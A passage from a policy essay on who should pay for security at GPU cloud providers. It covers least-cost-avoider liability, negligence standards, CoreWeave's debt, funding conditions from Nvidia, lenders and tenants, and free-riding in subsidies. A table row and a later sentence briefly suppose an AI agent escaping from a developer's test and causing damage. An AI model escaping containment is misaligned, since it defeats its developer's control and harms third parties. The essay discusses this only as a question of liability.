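Legal theorists have long argued that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk, as Anderson and Moore point out. Lawyers and economists call this party the least-cost avoider. Suppose a provider can prevent a $1 million loss by spending $10,000, while the tenant would have to spend $100,000. If the provider is liable, it will spend the $10,000, which it can recover through its prices. If the tenant bears the loss, it will spend $100,000 unless it can persuade the provider to act, and a stranger who has no contract with the provider can't even negotiate.

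| Fault | Cheapest avoider | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Old software on machines the provider manages | Provider | One system can update every machine |
| Old software on a bare-metal server | Tenant, for what it controls | It has root access and knows when a restart will do least harm |
| Default partition, all-powerful monitoring key or open management network | Provider | Only the provider can change these settings |
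| Unsafe factory setting or unclear instructions | Chip maker | One change helps every cloud |
| Unknown flaw in shared software | Software maker, with help from whoever has the best tools | One fix serves everyone |
| Tenant's leaked password or overly powerful key | Tenant | It can restrict or cancel the key |
| Real customer data on a supplier's test machines | The supplier, and the customer that sent the data | Either can remove what the tests don't need |
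| AI agent that escapes from a test | AI developer | It controls the test and can stop it |

Providers appear responsible for most of the faults in the SemiAnalysis audit, but chip makers can prevent some of them more cheaply than anyone else. Each cloud provider currently has to change the risky default setting on Nvidia's BlueField card. Nvidia could instead ask every buyer whether outsiders will rent the servers and configure the cards accordingly. Chip makers should also pay generously for reports of flaws. Nanos and colleagues write that AMD retroactively changed its bug bounty rules to refuse a researcher $10,000, although he had shown that an attacker could run commands on AMD systems. That is a quarter of 1% of what the programme in the example costs a single provider each year.

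Varian notes that the principle is correct only in special circumstances, such as when the parties' efforts add up. If both parties have to take care, making one of them pay for everything gives the other a reason to be careless. A tenant that knew its provider would repay every loss might stop protecting its passwords, and an intruder might need only one password.

Varian's answer is a negligence rule that sets a standard of care for each party. A provider that patched promptly and isolated its tenants from one another would owe nothing for a breach caused by a password that a tenant had published, but a provider that let tenants reach its management network would pay for the resulting harm. The standard also gives each party a level of security to aim for. Without one, each may do very little because it expects the others to do the same.

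A court can apply such a rule only if it can find out who fell short, which is difficult when the provider holds the logs. When an agent escapes from a developer's test, strict liability with smaller awards for careless victims would avoid much of this difficulty.

### What neoclouds can afford

Six cents an hour is a small fraction of what a neocloud charges, but it would take a large share of its profit. McKinsey estimates that over five years, a B200 bought without borrowing and rented out as bare metal earns a gross profit of about 65% of revenue, but an operating profit of only 8% after depreciation. In the example, that 8% would be $14 million, so a $4 million programme would use up almost 30% of it. McKinsey also warns that returns disappear if prices fall slightly or the GPUs are in use less than 80% of the time. Interest on loans reduces profit further.

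CoreWeave owed $47.5 billion at the end of September 2026, with almost $11 billion due in 2027, according to the Israeli business newspaper Globes. In the third quarter it made an operating profit of $207 million but paid $846 million in net interest, and it lost $709 million overall. In the first nine months of the year it spent $23.6 billion on property and equipment, while its operations brought in $5.6 billion.

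Investors are treating CoreWeave's debt as risky. The yield on its 2031 bonds was nearly 18% on December 4, 2026, according to *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*, from a German investor website. In late November, insuring $1 million of the company's debt against default for five years cost $131,400 a year. *KI-Schulden* (2026) reports that this price implies a 68% chance of default, but warns that the figure is calculated from a thinly traded market and shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

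Banks seem less worried about neoclouds as a group. Kulp reports in IT Brew that the data company Credit Benchmark puts neoclouds' chance of default at 4.8% a year, based on banks' own data. At that constant rate, the chance over five years would be about 22%. CoreWeave may be riskier than the average neocloud, but investors also charge extra for uncertainty, so 68% is probably too high. The research firm Gartner expects four in five neoclouds to fail or be bought by the end of the decade, and customers could benefit if the buyer has better security.

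CoreWeave has contracts worth $132.5 billion and $5.7 billion in unused credit, and its management expects its funding to cover its obligations for the coming year. A security programme of almost any size would cost little compared with the $23.6 billion it has spent on equipment.

But debt can change a sensible manager's decision, even when the cluster and the attackers are the same. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a redesign costs $10 million now and saves the provider $3 million a year for five years. A company that borrows at 7% would value those savings at $12.3 million today and go ahead, while one that borrows at 18% would value them at only $9.4 million and decline.

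Debt also matters when a provider is about to fail. Gartner's Mark McDonald told Kulp that a failed neocloud's assets would not vanish but might come with a new owner and new prices. He advises customers to find out what would happen to their data and how easily they could get it out. Security is probably most at risk in the months before a sale, because a company that can barely pay its lenders may not replace the engineer who patches its servers.

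Lack of money can therefore explain a delayed redesign, but not a default partition that nobody has deleted.

### Funding with conditions

Neoclouds depend so heavily on outside money that their backers could demand better security without waiting for a new law. The most important backer is Nvidia, which has committed or guaranteed so much that The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* calls it "something of a central bank" for these companies. It owns about 11% of CoreWeave, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Bańka AI zaczyna pękać?*, and has promised to buy the company's unsold computing capacity until April 2032 under an order worth $6.3 billion. In March it said it would invest $2 billion in Nebius, according to CNA's *Nvidia turmoil marks the end of easy money for the AI trade*.

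Nvidia already chooses which neoclouds to support. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said in November 2026 that the company was looking closely at which ones it helped to finance, according to *Warum CoreWeave, IREN und Nebius nach NVIDIAs Finanzierungs-Entwarnung wieder absacken*. Nvidia could also test whether a neocloud meets its security requirements for cloud partners, and refuse new money to any that fails.

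Nvidia's incentives are mixed, however, because it wants to sell chips quickly and a failed test would delay a sale. It should therefore let an independent firm do the testing and agree in advance what happens to a provider that fails.

Lenders could also require borrowers to pass a yearly security test. This would be a small addition to the financial conditions they already set, all of which CoreWeave was meeting at the end of September, according to Globes. But lenders mainly want their money back, and a hacked GPU is still worth something as collateral. They would worry much more about a break-in that drove away the borrower's biggest customer than about one that harmed a hospital.

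In its latest big loan, CoreWeave borrowed $4.35 billion for six years at about three percentage points above the reference rate, much less than its bonds yield. The GPUs it will use to serve Meta are the collateral, and Meta's payments should help to repay the loan. The lenders therefore have a strong interest in the security of Meta's cluster, but little in that of a shared cluster elsewhere.

A lender could also reward good security with a lower interest rate. If the provider in the example owed $300 million, a rate 0.75 percentage points lower would save it $2.25 million a year, just enough to make the programme worthwhile. But the lender would recover the lost interest only if each breach would otherwise have cost it at least $37.5 million. Most lenders would probably rather require the test and still charge the full rate.

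Large tenants have the most influence. McKinsey reports that some neoclouds get more than half their revenue from one or two customers. Brian Hopkins of the research firm Forrester estimates that about two-thirds of CoreWeave's cash flow comes from customers paying in advance, according to Rzeczpospolita. A customer that pays in advance is in effect another lender, and it could pay in instalments, each due only after the provider passes a test.

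The test would help others only if it covered the whole cloud company, not just the large tenant's own cluster. The tenant has some selfish reason to ask for this, because the same staff accounts and management tools may control both its cluster and the rest of the company's systems. It should ask before paying, while it still has bargaining power.

### Free-riding and rewarding neglect

When a developer pays to secure a cloud that several companies use, its competitors benefit for free. Varian's model suggests that each party may therefore try to leave the cost to others. If security depends on the parties' combined efforts and one party can commit first, it may do nothing and leave the work to the other. Security is then no better than if both had decided at the same time, and it is sometimes worse. A provider could attempt this by telling a worried tenant that it has no money for repairs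 this year.

Tenants could share the cost in proportion to the GPU-hours they rent. In the example, they would pay about 3 cents per GPU-hour, the same amount the provider would need to add to its price. A price rise would raise the same money without a committee, so tenants of a solvent provider have little need for a fund.

Free-riding is less of a problem when AI developers look for flaws in shared software. If Anthropic finds a flaw in Kubernetes, OpenAI and forty neoclouds also get the patch, and nobody is worse off. The only danger is that Anthropic will do too little of this work because it ignores the benefit to the others. Subsidizing the work also gives no provider an advantage over another.

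A subsidy for an individual provider can reward it for delaying. Suppose two providers compete and one has been paying for the $4 million programme. If a developer gives the other $2.2 million to catch up, the first provider has paid more for the same result. Other providers may then decide to wait for a subsidy too. The provider that delayed also has a reason to exaggerate its need by claiming it can't proceed without the full $4 million, and the developer can't see enough of its accounts to check.

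A fairer subsidy would go to every provider that passes an independent test, whenever it did the work, but this would cost more. If six of ten providers already had the programme, paying all ten would cost $22 million a year, compared with $8.8 million for only the four that lacked it. Most of the extra money would buy no additional security, but providers would no longer have a reason to delay the work until a subsidy was available.

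Developers can avoid much of this by limiting what they pay for. They could fund a one-off redesign at a small provider but not its yearly patching, require the provider to pay part of the bill, and release the money only when the work passes a test. They could also make the funding a loan. None of these conditions should apply to compensation for damage caused by a developer's own agents, because the developer owes that money.

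SemiAnalysis's free audits were a subsidy, and the providers with the most faults got the most help. The audits seem to have done little to weaken providers' incentives, because slow providers faced a deadline and exposure to their customers and investors. A developer that offers free help could attach the same terms.
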